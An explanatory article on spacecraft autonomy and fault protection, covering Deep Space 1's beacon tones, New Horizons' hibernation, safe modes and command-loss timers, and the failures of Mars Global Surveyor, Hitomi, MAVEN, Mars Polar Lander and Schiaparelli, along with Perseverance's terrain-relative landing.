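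In the validation report, *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, DeCoste, Finley and colleagues argue that a tone is a request to the ground, not a small piece of telemetry. They argue that anyone who thinks of it as telemetry will soon want it to carry a little more information.

A missing tone is harder to interpret. The spacecraft may have its beacon switched off, its antenna may be pointing away from Earth, or a fault may be preventing it from transmitting. The cause may also be on the ground, as in one test when high winds repeatedly stopped the receiving antenna. Sherwood and colleagues conclude that operators need to know the recent history of tones and the time since the last one. One missed tone may mean only that the spacecraft is busy, but several days without a tone indicate a problem.

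The planners of SIRTF, an infrared space telescope, considered a beacon that would transmit only when something was wrong. It could have cut the time to notice a problem from 12 hours to two, but silence would have meant either that the telescope was healthy or that it was too badly damaged to transmit. The nominal tone on Deep Space 1 reduced this ambiguity because the spacecraft had to transmit even when it was healthy.

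### Making and detecting a tone

To send a tone, the radio shifts the phase of its carrier wave back and forth at a steady rate. This moves the signal's power out of the carrier and into pairs of tones on either side of it. For "nominal", the strongest pair lies 20 kHz above and below the carrier. The other three messages use offsets of 25, 30 and 35 kHz. The receiver identifies the message from the gap between the two tones (40, 50, 60 or 70 kHz), so it does not need to know the exact carrier frequency.

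The signal can be too weak to see in a single second of recording, so the detector calculates a frequency spectrum for each short interval, corrects for any drift in frequency, and averages the results. Noise varies randomly from one spectrum to the next, so averaging N spectra reduces its fluctuations by a factor of √N, while the tones stay in place. With 1,000 one-second spectra, the fluctuations shrink by a factor of about 32. The detector then measures the energy at each of the four spacings and picks the one with the most. If that energy is below a set threshold, the detector reports no signal.

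A choice between four messages carries two bits, and sending it over 1,000 seconds gives a rate of 0.002 bits per second, low enough for a smaller antenna to receive. Sanchez Net, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *A Demand Access System for Deep Space Operations*, estimate that a receiver can in theory detect a tone about 15 decibels (some 32 times) weaker than the signal it would need to receive the same request as ordinary data. They consider a dish 18 to 20 metres across sufficient for the inner solar system and parts of the outer. An 18-metre dish has 28 per cent of the collecting area of the 34-metre antennas that the DSN uses for telemetry. In practice the tone's advantage is smaller, because the DSN promises reliable detection only for signals five to ten decibels stronger than the theoretical minimum.

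### Episodes, snapshots and learned limits

A spacecraft that has been out of contact for weeks has far more engineering data than it can send in one session. The software on Deep Space 1 therefore took a snapshot of every channel only at long intervals, for example every 15 minutes. When a reading crossed an alarm limit, the software also opened an episode, a more detailed record of that sensor and any related ones, including the minutes before the alarm. At the next contact the spacecraft would send an overview first, then the episodes, then the snapshots, and finally detailed records of events that engineers had chosen in advance, such as manoeuvres.

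Engineers usually set alarm limits wide enough for the most extreme normal conditions, but limits that wide can hide a fault in milder conditions. The beacon software could apply different limits to different activities, such as cruising, thrusting or manoeuvring. A more ambitious option, ELMER (Envelope Learning and Monitoring using Error Relaxation), was a statistical network trained on data from normal operation. A fixed alarm stays off while L ≤ T ≤ H, where T is the reading and L and H are constants. ELMER replaces the constants with functions, L(x) ≤ T ≤ H(x), where x stands for other readings and for recent averages and rates of change. It learns what the reading should be under the present conditions, without needing descriptions of possible faults.

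A ground test with recorded flight data shows the benefit of learned limits. ELMER detected an event that its training had not covered, in which the solar panels turned away from their usual angle to the Sun during a manoeuvre and a heater came on unexpectedly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the battery warmed from 12 to 17 °C. Fixed limits of 0 and 30 °C would not have triggered an alarm, but limits of 11 to 14 °C that ELMER had learned for those conditions would have.

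To raise such an alarm in flight, the software would sample the battery sensor once a second, identify the current activity as a manoeuvre, and find the reading outside its limits. It would then open an episode and retrieve one-minute summaries (minimum, maximum, average and rate of change) from, say, the previous five minutes, while continuing to record the battery and related channels. When the episode ends, the software stores one packet describing the event and at least one more describing individual channels. It can also change the beacon tone to "interesting" or "important". At the next contact, an engineer would see the episode near the top of the download and could open a graph of each channel.

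### What the 1999 tests found

The Goldstone station in California detected all four tones on 6 January 1999. In three tests in April, the beacon software on the spacecraft set the tone and the engineer at the detector identified it without knowing it in advance, though the tone was "interesting" every time. In those tests, the carrier frequency was 5 to 7 kHz from the prediction, and in at least two of them staff had to find the carrier before the spacecraft suppressed it. An automatic station would need better predictions or a wider search. After the camera had been used for navigation, the radio's temperature could make the frequency drift by more than 6 Hz per second, too fast for the detector to follow a weak signal, and the remedy was to wait four hours.

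The team never enabled the software that would have sent an urgent tone when fault protection could not fix a problem. The tests therefore showed that Earth could receive an urgent tone, but not that the spacecraft would send one in a real emergency.

The summaries had more problems at first. When the team switched them on in February, several channels raised alarms at once, because engineers had written many alarm limits in physical units while the spacecraft stored raw sensor numbers. In March the team found that the flight software was storing values from 128 to 255 as negative numbers, which made some limits impossible to set. Then temperature alarms went off because the spacecraft was moving away from the Sun and cooling.

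False alarms continued after these repairs. Some came from readings that had crossed their limits too briefly to show up in the slower telemetry sent to Earth. Others came when the probe turned to photograph asteroids, changing its temperatures and power use in ways engineers considered normal. The team had defined a manoeuvre as lasting only while the thrusters fired, so it extended the definition to include these turns.

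ELMER had enough memory for only ten temperature sensors. Two of its three alarms during the main mission were false, and the third was still unexplained when DeCoste and colleagues wrote their report. ELMER had no confirmed success in flight, and its best result remains the heater event on the ground. The episodes were less detailed than planned, with ten samples two minutes apart, because the team feared that repeated alarms would fill the telemetry buffer.

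Nobody relied on the beacon to run the mission, so the team could only estimate the savings for a planned extension:

| Antenna cost per four weeks | Without beacon | With beacon |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour telemetry sessions | $19,465 (four) | $9,733 (two) |
| Four-hour midweek checks | $9,733 (four) | None |
| Half-hour beacon sessions | None | $1,217 (four) |
| Total | $29,198 | $10,950 |

The saving is 30 hours of antenna time, or $18,248, not counting any reduction in staff. The estimate assumes a 34-metre antenna throughout, so the entire saving comes from fewer and shorter sessions.

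### New Horizons

The validation report lists missions to Europa and Pluto among the next users, but NASA cancelled both before launch. In 2007, New Horizons, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built and launched towards Pluto in 2006, became the first mission to routinely use hibernation with a beacon, SpaceNews reported. Hibernation, unlike safe mode, is planned. The spacecraft spins steadily to keep its antenna pointed at Earth, keeps many of its systems off to reduce wear, and sends one tone a week. *No Sleeping Back on Earth!* (Stern, 2017) describes seven possible tones, one "green" for good health and the rest shades of "red".

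At launch, the onboard software of New Horizons had 126 rules for judging the spacecraft's health, according to *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (2007). A reading must stay out of range for a set time before the software responds. For some rules, the software has to calculate the value it checks. To look for a fuel leak, for example, it works out the volume of gas in the tank from the gas's pressure and temperature and compares it with an earlier value. Depending on the rule, the software can respond by making a repair, sending a red beacon or putting the spacecraft into safe mode.

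On the way to Pluto, New Horizons spent 1,873 days in 18 hibernations lasting 36 to 202 days each, according to the Southwest Research Institute, which leads the mission's science. *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* (Bowman, 2023) reports six red beacons in the primary mission, or roughly one for every 45 weeks of hibernation.

New Horizons' latest hibernation, its longest, began on 7 August 2025 and lasted 321 days. *New Horizons begins record hibernation in Kuiper Belt* (Oxford, 2025) gives the previous record as 273 days, set in 2022–23. On 23 June 2026 controllers confirmed that the spacecraft, 9.5 billion km away, had woken on stored commands. According to NASA (2026), every weekly beacon during the hibernation was green, and operators sent no commands and retrieved no data. If the spacecraft could still send seven different tones, those 46 or so beacons contained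 at most 130 bits in total, about as much as 16 characters of text.

Another APL spacecraft, the Parker Solar Probe, used a beacon tone in December 2024 to report that it had survived its closest pass of the Sun. The DSN now offers tone detection as a standard service. Sanchez Net and colleagues have prototyped a system in which a spacecraft would send a tone to reserve a large antenna within hours, with the same four levels of urgency as Deep Space 1.

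### Who decides what operators see

A beacon lets the onboard software determine when operators check on it. On Deep Space 1, the software also selected most of the data they would see, using the same alarm limits for both purposes. A fault that crosses no limit therefore produces a nominal tone and no episode in the telemetry summary. The Remote Agent's deadlock is a plausible example, since every reading may have been normal for a spacecraft under thrust.

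DeCoste and colleagues recommend building the beacon into fault protection, whose checks were more sophisticated than theirs. That should catch more faults, but the repair software, the tone and the summary would then all miss the same ones. The snapshots offer some protection because the spacecraft records them whether or not there is an alarm. On New Horizons, the power unit, which is separate from the main computer, also monitors the computer's activity and can switch to the backup.

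The designers reply that budgets were already reducing contact to once a week, so continuous full telemetry was not an option. An ion engine that stopped just after a session could stay off for most of that week, and Deep Space 1 would miss its asteroid if it lost more than a few weeks of thrust. A cheap tone between sessions would reveal the problem within a few days.

This is convincing when the tones are added to the full sessions. But the cost estimate is based on also dropping every second telemetry session, so a fault the software missed could go unseen for two weeks instead of one. How much full telemetry an operator can safely give up depends on how often the software misses faults, and the 1999 experiment was too short to measure that.

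### Operators out of practice

In *A Beacon Monitoring System for Automated Management Operations*, Swartwout and Kitts, who were designing a four-tone beacon for a small Stanford satellite, warned that a sudden emergency after months of quiet puts operators under stress, which can lead to poor judgement and errors. They also expected that operators who trusted the spacecraft to monitor itself would know it less well. Their partial remedy was software that would automatically find the relevant emergency plans and engineering documents.

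New Horizons relied more on practice. Its designers planned to wake it for about 60 days each year, partly to keep the team trained, according to *Overview of the New Horizons Science Payload* (2007). The original plan would have cut operations to about three full-time posts for most of the cruise, but the mission secured money for about four more. Some flight controllers kept working on New Horizons for as little as a tenth of their time, so they had little to relearn when they returned full-time. During hibernations the team wrote and tested the commands for the Pluto flyby. It rehearsed them on the spacecraft in 2012 and 2013, and held surprise drills in which a key engineer might get a card saying they were on an island without internet.

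A real emergency came on 4 July 2015, ten days before the flyby. The main computer became overloaded while compressing old data and storing the flyby commands at the same time, so the backup took over and put the spacecraft into safe mode. Signals took almost nine hours to make the round trip, which left time for four exchanges before the flyby sequence was due to start. The team planned to use three and keep one in reserve. The sequence began on time on 7 July. The mission lost almost three days of observations, none of them top priority.

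But by then the team had been working with an awake spacecraft for seven months. The six red beacons are closer to the situation Swartwout and Kitts had in mind. The team recovered from all six, though no hibernation before Pluto lasted more than 202 days.

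## Spacecraft that fall silent: safe mode and command-loss timers

When New Horizons went into safe mode ten days before reaching Pluto, its team could still exchange messages with it, though slowly. Safe mode depends on such a link because people have to restore normal operations. Voyager 2 lost its link with Earth in 2023 and regained it within two weeks. Mars Global Surveyor, the Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi and MAVEN lost theirs permanently.

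### From a bad reading to safe mode

On JPL spacecraft, fault detection starts with monitors, small programs that compare a measurement with a preset threshold. Morgan explains in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that a monitor may count how many readings in a row are out of limits to avoid reacting to a single odd one. Engineers call this a persistence filter.

A subsystem's own software handles any fault it can repair without disturbing other subsystems, and the main computer handles the rest. Morgan would automate a response only where controllers on the ground cannot act, or cannot act in time. One example is a fuel-tank valve failing to close on the Cassini probe at Saturn. The first warning would take more than an hour to reach Earth, and the pressure could become catastrophic before it arrived.

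Safe mode is the general-purpose response for faults that need human diagnosis. The software typically takes these steps:

1. It ends the command sequence that is running. Unless the sequence is a critical one, only people can restart it.
2. It switches off every device the spacecraft can do without.
3. It turns the spacecraft to an attitude that should keep temperatures within limits and, on a solar-powered craft, light the panels.
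4. It switches to a low-gain antenna, whose wide beam needs only rough pointing but carries little data.
5. It waits for commands.

A spacecraft that has lost track of its orientation looks for the Sun first, since a simple sensor can detect it. Hitomi's software, for example, would stop any rotation faster than 0.08 degrees per second, turn the satellite about each axis in turn until the sensor found the Sun, and then spin it slowly with its panels in the light. A deep-space probe must also find Earth. Stored tables give the angle between the Sun and Earth as seen from the probe, so Earth must lie on a cone around the Sun's direction. A star tracker, which is a camera that recognises star patterns, lets the probe work out where on the cone Earth is. A probe without one can rotate slowly about the line to the Sun so that its antenna's beam sweeps across Earth once per turn.

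Safe mode cannot help in a total power failure, because the computer that runs it would shut down. A separate under-voltage response therefore disconnects non-essential equipment and isolates the faulty device quickly enough to preserve the computer's memory. During a critical event, such as entering orbit, the software prioritizes completing the event over the spacecraft's safety.

Morgan also writes that designers assume faults occur one at a time, and that further alarms during a response are symptoms of the first fault. Designers don't usually require fault protection to cover operator errors or design flaws.

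### The command-loss timer

A monitor can detect an out-of-range reading, but a dead receiver may not produce one. The onboard software may then be unable to distinguish it from a working receiver that is getting no signal. Commands may also stop arriving because the ground antenna has failed, interference is blocking the signal, the spacecraft is pointing the wrong way, or operators have switched off the receiver by mistake.

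The command-loss timer responds to silence as if the fault were on board. Sometimes the fault is actually on Earth, such as a broken antenna in California, which the spacecraft cannot fix. Swapping receivers is then unnecessary and may interrupt some observations. But if the receiver has failed and the software does not swap it, no command can ever get through to fix the problem.

When the timer runs out, the software tries other equipment. With two receivers and two antennas, for instance, it must stay with each of the four combinations long enough for controllers on Earth to try it. Most fault responses stop after their last step so that a false alarm cannot keep them running for ever, but the command-loss response repeats until a command arrives.

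Command-loss timers are usually set to days or weeks. A short setting causes false alarms when the ground team is busy, but a long one delays the repair. In April 1978, Voyager 2's seven-day timer caused a false alarm and then saved the spacecraft. Controllers let a week pass without sending a command, and the spacecraft switched to its backup receiver, which turned out to be defective. The software later switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed permanently. After another week the timer ran out again and returned Voyager 2 to the backup, which it has used ever since.

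The need for a timer depends on the mission. Morgan lists a command-loss response for Cassini and for the comet probe Stardust, but none for CloudSat, a satellite in Earth orbit. The response also needs testing, since it may not run until something has gone wrong. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) criticises the Mars Polar Lander project for not fully verifying before launch that the lander could switch to its backup equipment when the timer ran out.

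### Voyager 2: a realignment already on the schedule

On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth. The spacecraft was 19.9 billion km away, so the centre of its beam missed the planet by about 700 million km. Voyager 2 could no longer receive ordinary commands, and its data did not reach Earth.

NASA (2023) explained that Voyager 2's stored program resets its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna pointed at Earth. The next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the mistake. Because it was scheduled by date, it did not depend on a monitor detecting a fault or a timer measuring the silence.

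Controllers tried to restore contact sooner. By 1 August, several Deep Space Network antennas working together had detected Voyager 2's carrier signal, which was too faint to yield data but confirmed that the spacecraft was working. The Canberra station then sent a command to turn the antenna back toward Earth, which NASA called an interstellar "shout", without knowing whether Voyager 2 would receive it. The command and the reply each took 18.5 hours to travel. Controllers began receiving data again on 4 August.

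The October reset was therefore not needed to save the mission. It gave controllers a second chance if the shout failed, and they had good reason to trust it because Voyager 2 performed the same reset routinely.

### Mars Global Surveyor: one upload, two faults

Mars Global Surveyor stored two copies of its control settings, one for each of its redundant control systems. In September 2005 operators updated the direction in which the main antenna should point in contingency mode, the spacecraft's equivalent of safe mode. They changed the two copies at different times and entered the number with slightly different precision. The difference was trivial, but a later memory readout showed that the copies did not match, and in June 2006 the team sent a correction.

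According to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, the correction went to the wrong memory addresses. It disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna direction for contingency mode. Neither error caused visible trouble for five months.

On 2 November 2006 the spacecraft turned its panels away from the Sun on command, a routine way to control temperature. With the limits disabled, one panel ran into its mechanical stop. Fault protection registered a jammed drive, switched to the backup drive controller and started contingency mode. During a scheduled 13-minute contact, operators saw many alarms, but the telemetry also showed the panel moving freely on the backup controller and gave no sign of immediate danger. At the next contact, about two hours later, the normal signal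 was missing.

In its contingency attitude, the spacecraft had one of its two batteries in direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and the power software treated the high temperature as a sign of overcharging and ended charging too soon on every orbit. The other battery could not support the full load, and both were probably empty within 12 hours. The corrupted setting kept the antenna pointed away from Earth. Radio science equipment on the ground had recorded a faint signal from the spacecraft hours after the first fault, but engineers did not find the recording until the following week.

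With a working link at the second contact, operators would have had perhaps nine hours to see the hot battery and turn the spacecraft. That is far longer than a radio round trip to Mars, so light delay was not the obstacle. A single bad upload had both triggered contingency mode and cut the spacecraft's link to Earth, a combination that the one-fault-at-a-time assumption does not cover. A separate weakness was that the programmed response did not ensure a thermally safe attitude, according to NASA's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*.

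The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were inadequate to catch the errors. Staff and budgets had shrunk as NASA extended the mission. The board found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss, though it judged that such cuts can increase risk.

### Hitomi: correcting a rotation that did not exist

Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched the Hitomi satellite in February 2016 into an orbit only 575 km high, where radio signals from the ground arrive in a few milliseconds. Hitomi was still out of contact for most of the day, because its main ground station could reach it only five times a day, for about ten minutes each time.

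Hitomi calculated its orientation using gyroscopes, which measured how fast it was turning, and a star tracker, which measured where it was pointing. Gyroscopes have a small steady error, called bias, which makes the calculated orientation drift. A bias of 0.01 degrees per second makes the orientation wrong by 0.1 degrees after ten seconds. The software used the star tracker's measurements to estimate the bias and subtract it.

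After each turn to a new target, the software restarted this estimate with settings that made it respond strongly to new data, so observations could resume quickly. The estimated bias normally jumped, then settled as measurements came in. But early on 26 March the star tracker dropped out just after the restart, probably because it had too few bright stars in view, according to JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016). The estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour instead of returning to nearly zero.

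The software was now calculating a rotation that did not exist. It tried to cancel this rotation with the reaction wheels, flywheels that turn a satellite when their speed changes, and so made Hitomi actually rotate. The star tracker recovered about four minutes later and gave correct measurements, but the software rejected any reading that differed from its own estimate by more than one degree. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the difference exceeds one degree in less than three minutes.

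A sun sensor could have exposed the error. The designers had kept it out of the fault check because its accurate range was only 20 degrees, while the satellite could normally point its panels up to 30 degrees from the Sun. They feared that including the sensor would trigger unnecessary safe modes and reduce observing time. Instead, the software checked a Sun angle calculated from its own estimate of the satellite's orientation, so the check contained the same error.

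| Japan time, 26 March | What happened | Telemetry on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 03:22 | Planned end of the turn to a new target | None since 03:13 |
| About 04:10 | The bias estimate stuck and the satellite began to rotate | None |
| 05:49–06:02 | Power was low and temperatures were abnormal | Received in Spain |
| 07:31–07:44 | The satellite was still rotating | Received in Spain |
| 09:52–10:04 | The panels faced about 123 degrees away from the Sun, and the wheels were near their limit | Received in Australia |
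| 10:06–10:10 (estimated) | The software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters | None |
| About 10:37 (estimated) | The satellite broke up | None |

Telemetry showing the problem reached the ground three times, but nobody was monitoring it live. From 17 March JAXA had used the overseas stations only to measure the satellite's distance. The designers had also considered an automatic alarm for long gaps in accepted star tracker data, but decided to have ground operators watch for the gaps instead. The project did not explain this task properly to the operators.

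Hitomi normally used magnetic coils to take momentum out of the wheels, but control of the coils also relied on the wrong orientation estimate. The wheels kept gathering momentum until they reached their limit, and the software switched to the thrusters.

The thruster settings had been wrong for nearly four weeks. In late February Hitomi had extended a long instrument mount, which changed its balance, so a support company calculated new values for how long each thruster should fire. An operator had to copy 24 numbers from one program into another, changing any negative ones to positive. The operator, who was doing this for the first time and without a manual, left the minus sign on six of them. Nobody checked the result in the simulator, and JAXA ordered the upload without noticing that this check had been skipped.

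In a simplified example from the investigation, the spacecraft needs to turn in the negative direction about one axis, so thrusters 2 and 4 should fire for 100 seconds. With the wrong signs, the software calculates −100 seconds for thrusters 2 and 4 and zero for thrusters 1 and 3. A fuel-saving step then subtracts the smallest value from all four, leaving 100 seconds for thrusters 1 and 3 and zero for thrusters 2 and 4. This is the correct command for a turn in the opposite direction.

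So the thrusters could turn the satellite in only one direction about each axis, and it spun faster and faster. JAXA calculated that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees per second, or 25 turns a minute. It stopped trying to recover the satellite on 28 April.

### MAVEN: safe mode and an unexplained spin

NASA lost contact with MAVEN when the spacecraft passed behind Mars in December 2025. All of its subsystems had been working normally before then. Recordings of the raw radio signals later yielded a fragment of telemetry from after the passage, which showed the spacecraft in safe mode and rotating unusually fast, according to NASA. *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.' Scientists hail MAVEN's legacy* (2026) reports that it was turning about 2.7 times a minute and that commands to reboot its computers had no effect. Scientific American reported that the Curiosity rover looked for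 MAVEN from the surface on two days in mid-December but could not find it.

A review board concluded that the rotation had drained the batteries, leaving the radio without power, and that the spacecraft was unrecoverable. In June 2026 NASA was still investigating the root cause and expected the board's final report later that year. By early December there was no sign of the report.

It is therefore unclear whether safe mode contributed to MAVEN's loss or started only after something else had gone wrong. So far, the case shows only that a spacecraft can run out of power even after entering safe mode.

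### What might have saved them

Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi both failed while their software was running as programmed. On each, the software misread the spacecraft's condition and started a fallback that used wrong values from an earlier upload. Those values had caused no obvious trouble until then. Operators did not step in because Mars Global Surveyor's antenna was pointing away from Earth and nobody read Hitomi's telemetry in time.

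One remedy is to check the software's estimates against an independent sensor. JAXA now recommends that when star tracker data are unavailable, fault protection should use direct measurements such as the sun sensor's output or the power from the solar panels. The evidence for this is strong, though it comes from a reconstruction of the accident. At 21.7 degrees per hour, Hitomi needed less than three hours to turn 60 degrees, the full width of its normal range. A check on the measured Sun angle should have raised an alarm by about 7 a.m., three hours before the thrusters fired. In JAXA's analysis, that alarm would have started a different safe mode, which used the wheels and reset the faulty estimate. The sensor needs a wide enough view, however, or the check will cause the interruptions that Hitomi's designers wanted to avoid.

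Some evidence from operations supports better checks on uploaded values. Command errors on four missions, including Mars Global Surveyor, led JPL to review how it prepared and sent commands. After JPL adopted nine recommendations, later missions had a lower error rate, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005). But the fatal upload to Mars Global Surveyor came more than a year after NASA published that lesson. A simulator run would probably have caught Hitomi's wrong values, because JAXA's later simulations with those values reproduced the runaway spin. JAXA now wants operators to use values verified before launch where possible, and to test any others in a simulator before sending them.

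There is less evidence for simpler fallbacks. McDonald and Lightsey recommend fewer, clearer operating modes and rules for how faults interact in *Fault Management in Small Satellites*, based on their work with two small spacecraft. NASA's software engineering handbook gives the example of the Soyuz crew capsule, which can return to Earth on a steep, unsteered path if its main attitude control fails. Crews landed safely that way in 2007 and 2008.

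The handbook also warns that a different kind of backup helps only if it shares no point of failure with the main system. Hitomi's thrusters were separate from its wheels, but they depended on a table that nobody had checked. Mars Global Surveyor's duplicate control systems did not protect it from a wrong setting, and the fatal upload was meant to make their settings match. After that loss, NASA's review board was preparing to recommend that other missions examine their contingency modes for overheating, which engineers can do on the ground before a spacecraft needs those modes.

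## Landing on Mars and sampling asteroids with no override

A lander falling through the Martian atmosphere cannot go into safe mode and wait for help. It will reach the surface within minutes, so its software has to deal with any problem before then.

When the Perseverance rover landed on 18 February 2021, its signals took more than 11 minutes to reach Earth, according to JPL's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile*. By the time controllers learned that the seven-minute descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for about four minutes. Even with Mars at its nearest, a warning to Earth and a reply would have taken six of the seven minutes.

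A spacecraft sampling a small asteroid is also too far away to steer live. But it approaches at perhaps ten centimetres per second, and the asteroid's gravity is so weak that a short thruster burn carries the spacecraft away. Engineers can therefore give it a rule for breaking off the attempt, though such a rule would be useless to a Mars lander.

### Perseverance's descent

The capsule carrying Perseverance entered the atmosphere at about 20,000 km/h. Its software then made a series of decisions, each depending on the result of the last.

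| Stage | Decision on board | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| Guided entry | Which way to direct the capsule's lift | Estimated position relative to the target |
| Parachute | When to open it | Speed and distance to the target |
| Descent under the parachute | Where the lander is, and which spot to aim for | Camera images, an orbital map and a hazard map |
| Powered descent | How to steer to that spot | Radar and motion sensors |
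| Touchdown | When to cut the cables holding the rover | Signs that the ground is carrying the rover's weight |

Perseverance's capsule flew at a slight tilt, which gave it some lift. When the air pushed it off course, small thrusters on its back changed the direction of that lift, according to SciTechDaily. The parachute was safe to open once the capsule had slowed to about 1,600 km/h. Curiosity, which landed in 2012 with much the same equipment, had opened its parachute at a set speed. Perseverance's software also calculated the distance to the target and picked the moment that would bring the rover closest to it. The possible opening times spanned only a few seconds, within limits engineers had set.

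About 20 seconds later the heat shield fell away, uncovering the radar and the landing camera. A parachute alone cannot slow a one-tonne rover enough in such thin air, so a rocket-powered descent stage took over for the last two kilometres and lowered the rover on cables. The rover touched down at 2.6 km/h, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA releases first-of-its-kind high-definition video of Mars rover landing*. The software detected touchdown from a lasting drop in thrust, because the descent stage's engines needed less thrust once the ground was carrying the rover. A blade then cut the cables and the descent stage flew clear.

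### Matching photographs to a map

Perseverance's landing site, Jezero Crater, is 45 km wide and contains cliffs, rock fields and dunes. JPL's *Tricky Terrain Helping to Assure a Safe Rover Landing* quotes engineer Andrew Johnson as saying that landing on such a hazard could be catastrophic for the mission. Engineers could see many of the hazards in orbital images, but a lander that relies on its last position update from Earth and its own motion sensors can only estimate its position. Under the parachute, Perseverance's position error could have been as large as 3.2 km (Johnson, 2021, *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System*).

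Terrain-relative navigation removes most of that error by comparing photographs of the ground with a map stored on board. The camera starts work at up to 4,200 metres and takes about one picture a second. The software corrects patches of each picture for the lander's tilt and height, so that they have the same scale and orientation as the map. It then slides a patch across the map and calculates a match score at each position. A standard score is

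r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness of corresponding pixels in the patch and the map, and ā and b̄ are the averages. A perfect match scores 1 and unrelated ground scores about 0. Because the formula uses differences from the average, it does not matter if one picture is brighter overall.

With an error of 3.2 km, a patch could belong almost anywhere in an area more than 6 km across. The software therefore starts by searching widely for a few large patches, five from each of three pictures. Some patches will resemble the wrong piece of ground, so it discards any match that disagrees with the others. It combines the rest with the motion-sensor readings to get a rough position. It then needs to search only a small window around each landmark's expected position, which leaves time to match up to 150 small patches per picture. The system was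 designed to cut the error to about 40 metres within ten seconds.

Johnson also lists the conditions the method needs. The lander must tilt by less than 45 degrees, turn more slowly than 50 degrees per second, and descend at between 60 and 115 metres per second. The ground must have enough visible detail and no steep slopes. The Sun must be between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon, presumably because different shadows would make the ground look unlike the map. People could meet some of these conditions in advance by choosing the site and arrival time.

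Once the software had a position, it consulted a hazard map that people had made from orbital pictures. Zheng, Shamah and colleagues (2022), in *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*, explain that it selected the safest target within reach, given fuel and other constraints. People had already graded the safety of the ground, so the software did not use the camera to judge it. Rocks too small to show up from orbit remained a risk, which the mapmakers could only infer from the surrounding terrain.

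Perseverance could also have landed without a position fix. Johnson's team kept the link between the vision system and the older landing system simple, so that a fault in one would not harm the other. Without a fix, the rover would have come down wherever the wind and the parachute took it, with a greater chance of hitting a hazard, but the rest of the landing sequence would have been unaffected.

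Engineers tested the vision system on a helicopter over Mars-like terrain and simulated thousands of landings, according to NASA. The rover had to land within 60 metres of the spot its software chose. Chen, Casoliva and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy*, divided that allowance among errors in locating the target, errors that built up after the last camera fix, and errors in steering. Before the landing, their best estimate of the error was 33 metres, and pictures taken afterwards showed that the rover missed by 5 metres. One landing cannot show how often the system would succeed, but a result this far inside the estimate suggests that the engineers were cautious.

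### Mars Polar Lander: a signal from the legs

NASA's Mars Polar Lander appeared to be working normally as it approached Mars on 3 December 1999. It turned its antenna away from Earth to enter the atmosphere, as planned, and no one received a signal from it again.

Mars Polar Lander had to stop its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or their thrust could have tipped it over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) explains that the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and that the jolt could trigger a false contact signal lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and accepted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown, so a false signal lasting 20 milliseconds or more would always count.

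Some of the project's engineers knew about these false signals. The system requirements said that the software must not use the sensor data until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres, about a minute after the legs unfolded. In simplified form, the software worked like this:

```
100 times a second, for each leg:
    contact = false              (this line was missing)
    if the last two readings were both positive:
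        contact = true
    if contact is true, and the sensor is healthy,
       and the altitude has reached 40 m:
        stop the engines
```

Because that line was missing, "contact" stayed true after the jolt, even though the sensor had returned to normal. At 40 metres, the software also checked for faulty sensors by looking for any that showed contact at that moment. None did, so they all passed, and every condition for stopping the engines was met. The lander would have fallen the last 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 80 km/h.

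The software did not check whether a touchdown was physically possible. At 40 metres the lander was descending at about 13 metres per second with its engines braking, so it could not have reached the ground in less than three seconds, and any touchdown signal before then had to be false. Even without that calculation, the software could have required a fresh signal. The engineers of a similar lander planned for 2001 added the missing line of code to do this.

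Tests before launch should have revealed the error. Spaceflight Now reported that in a full-scale test of the landing gear, the sensors gave no signal because they were wired wrongly, and that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring. Engineers had also left out the rule about ignoring the sensors above 40 metres when they turned the system requirements into a software specification, so nobody tested the software for it.

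Reviewers also came close to finding the fault. After NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to work out how the landing could fail. They identified a false touchdown signal as one possibility, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its tests satisfied them. They had reviewed what the software was meant to do, which differed from what the code did. Their report is dated two days before the landing.

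All the evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the lander sent no telemetry during its descent. The project had decided to spend money only on what directly contributed to landing. JPL's review board called this decision defensible for the project but indefensible for the Mars programme, since later missions would learn nothing from a loss. The main evidence comes from tests with the 2001 lander, in which the sensors signalled contact during four of five leg deployments. The board had little doubt about the cause, though it considered six other failures plausible.

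### Schiaparelli: an altitude below zero

ESA's test lander Schiaparelli did send telemetry on its way down, to the orbiter that had carried it to Mars. Investigators could therefore follow its failure almost second by second. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, the inquiry's public report, gives the sequence for 19 October 2016:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute opens, and the lander swings faster than its rotation sensor can measure |
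| 14:46:03 | A timer releases the heat shield |
| 14:46:19 | The radar starts and measures distances correctly |
| 14:46:46 | The software accepts the radar data despite a failed consistency check |
| 14:46:49 | The software releases the parachute and the back shell |
| 14:46:51 | The engines start |
| 14:46:54 | The engines stop, about 3.7 km above the ground |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the surface at about 150 metres per second |
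| 14:48:05 | Planned landing time |

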